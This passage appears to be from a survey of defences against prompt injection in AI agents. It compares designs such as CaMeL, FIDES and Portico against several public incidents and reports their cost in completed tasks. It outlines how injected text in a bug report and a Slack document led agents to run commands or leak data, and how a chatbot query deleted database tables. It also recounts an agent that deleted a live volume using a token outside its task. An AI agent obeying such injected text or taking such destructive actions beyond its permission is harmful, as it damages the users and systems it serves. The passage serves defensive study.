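Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both assume that tools have a clear meaning. FIDES relies on a list of the data each tool reads and writes. If a database trigger changes a table that isn't on the list, FIDES gives the new data no label or the wrong one.

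| Design | Where it gets a tool's effects | An effect it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | The tool's description and the developer's rules | A chat service that opens every link in a message |
| FIDES | A declared list of what each tool reads and writes | A trigger that changes another table |
| Iyer and Babu's tool list | Risk levels that people assign | A "read-only" query tool that can delete tables |
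| Portico | A catalog that matches each call to a resource and an effect | A test volume that also holds live data |
| Adam and colleagues' analysis | The tool's code | Anything that happens in a database or web service |

Only the last design checks a declaration against the code, and even there the developer needs some other source for what happens beyond it.

### Would they have prevented the public failures?

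Of the four cases, these designs would have helped most with Cline, where a bug report led an agent to run a program that could alter a shared cache. CaMeL's plan for answering a bug report would probably contain no shell command, and text in the report couldn't have added one. FIDES would have refused to run a command that untrusted text had influenced. Iyer and Babu's software would have hidden the command tool if the task didn't need it. None of these designs has to account for the cache, because each stops the attacker before the attack reaches it. But Cline's developers had copied the title of each report into the agent's instructions. With CaMeL or FIDES, they would have had to treat the title as untrusted data to keep the attack from entering through the trusted request.

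In the Slack case, instructions in a document made an agent leak a message from another channel through a link preview. A CaMeL plan to summarize the document and post the summary would have protected that message because it would have no step for reading the other channel. But the quarantined model could still have leaked some of the document's own text by putting it in a link in the summary. The FIDES tests used a policy that let untrusted text influence a Slack message only if the message contained no web addresses and leaked nothing confidential. A rule like that would have stopped the leak, but writing it requires already knowing that links in Slack are dangerous.

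The designs would have given less protection to Anthropic's Postgres server, where a query could end its read-only transaction and delete the tables. In Datadog's example, the attacker was the chatbot's user. CaMeL and FIDES normally treat the user's request as trusted, and a developer would probably have declared the query tool harmless. A developer could label the public's requests as untrusted, but a chatbot that couldn't act on them would be little use. A fixed set of prepared queries would have prevented the deletion.

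The PocketOS agent deleted a live volume using a token from an unrelated file, with no attacker involved. FIDES would not have blocked the deletion if every file the agent read counted as trusted. Portico fits this case best because it would have blocked the agent from opening a file outside the task, provided the task contract was well written and Portico checked every shell command. Limiting the agent to certain web domains would have helped only if the task didn't need Railway, because Railway accepts both harmless requests and deletions at the same domain. None of the designs would have preserved the backups once the volume was deleted.

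### Approval by a person

Developers often have a person approve risky calls, and several of these designs use approval as a fallback. How much approval helps depends on who is asked and what they can see. The Postgres chatbot's user was the attacker and would have approved the query. Cline's agent ran automatically, with nobody to ask. At PocketOS, a request to delete a volume might have alerted the developer, but if the request had described the volume as part of staging, as the agent believed, the developer might well have approved it.

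Approval works best for an action that the user expects and can read in full. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think approval is reasonable for an email assistant, since the user has asked for the email and can check it before it goes out. Even then, a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters, and checking a message is harder over a voice interface. They expect an agent that runs shell commands to make many approval requests that most people couldn't understand. They consider step-by-step approval impractical for the database agent, because the number of requests grows with every question and retry.

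They also warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. Costa and colleagues and Adam and colleagues give much the same warning, but none of the three papers measures the effect. Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed 11 real attacks on agents and identified a person as a weak link in two. This shows that approval can fail, but not how quickly people stop paying attention. The concern is plausible, and a company could measure the effect by occasionally inserting a harmless request that a careful person should reject.

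Until someone has better data, it makes sense to ask users for approval rarely and to show them more each time. With CaMeL's records, a request to send an email could show that the recipient came from the user and the text from a stranger's calendar invitation, so the user would know which part to check.

### The cost in completed tasks

All of these limits can stop an agent from doing something useful. The table compares each design with a less restricted agent in the same study.

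| Design and test | Less restricted agent | With the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| FIDES on AgentDojo, average of the four environments | 84% | 50% |
| Portico on tasks that cross file boundaries | 97% with a fixed allowlist | 87% |
| Iyer and Babu's tool list on their own tasks | 100% | 100% |

The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the studies used different models, rules and tasks. Iyer and Babu wrote both the tasks and the tool declarations, so their result is closer to a best case. Their result also depends on λ. When λ was 0.5, the software selected a dangerous shortcut and then blocked it for lack of authorization, and half of the tasks that needed authorization failed.

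Agents that work through a screen lost more performance. Foerster and colleagues' design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. That figure was measured without any rules about values, which would probably lower it further.

Some of the losses occur because the model handles the design badly. With GPT-4o, FIDES often failed because the model confused variable names. When Costa and colleagues switched to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are old as of late 2026, so current ones would probably fail fewer tasks for this reason.

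A better model can't complete the tasks that the rules are meant to block. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks these tasks because a stranger could have written the file. By the researchers' count, about 43% of the banking and chat tasks have a next step that depends on data the agent has to read, compared with only 5% of the office tasks. A company can therefore estimate much of the loss in completed tasks in advance by counting how often its agents have to take instructions from what they read.

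Portico's losses depend more on how well someone writes the task contract. When Santos-Grueiro removed the option of requesting more access, the agent stayed within its limits but completed only 21% of the tasks. In tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, compared with all 42 when access never expired. Some contracts withdrew access too early or gave the agent no way to ask for it again. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long a contract takes to write, which may be a bigger burden for many companies than the failed tasks.
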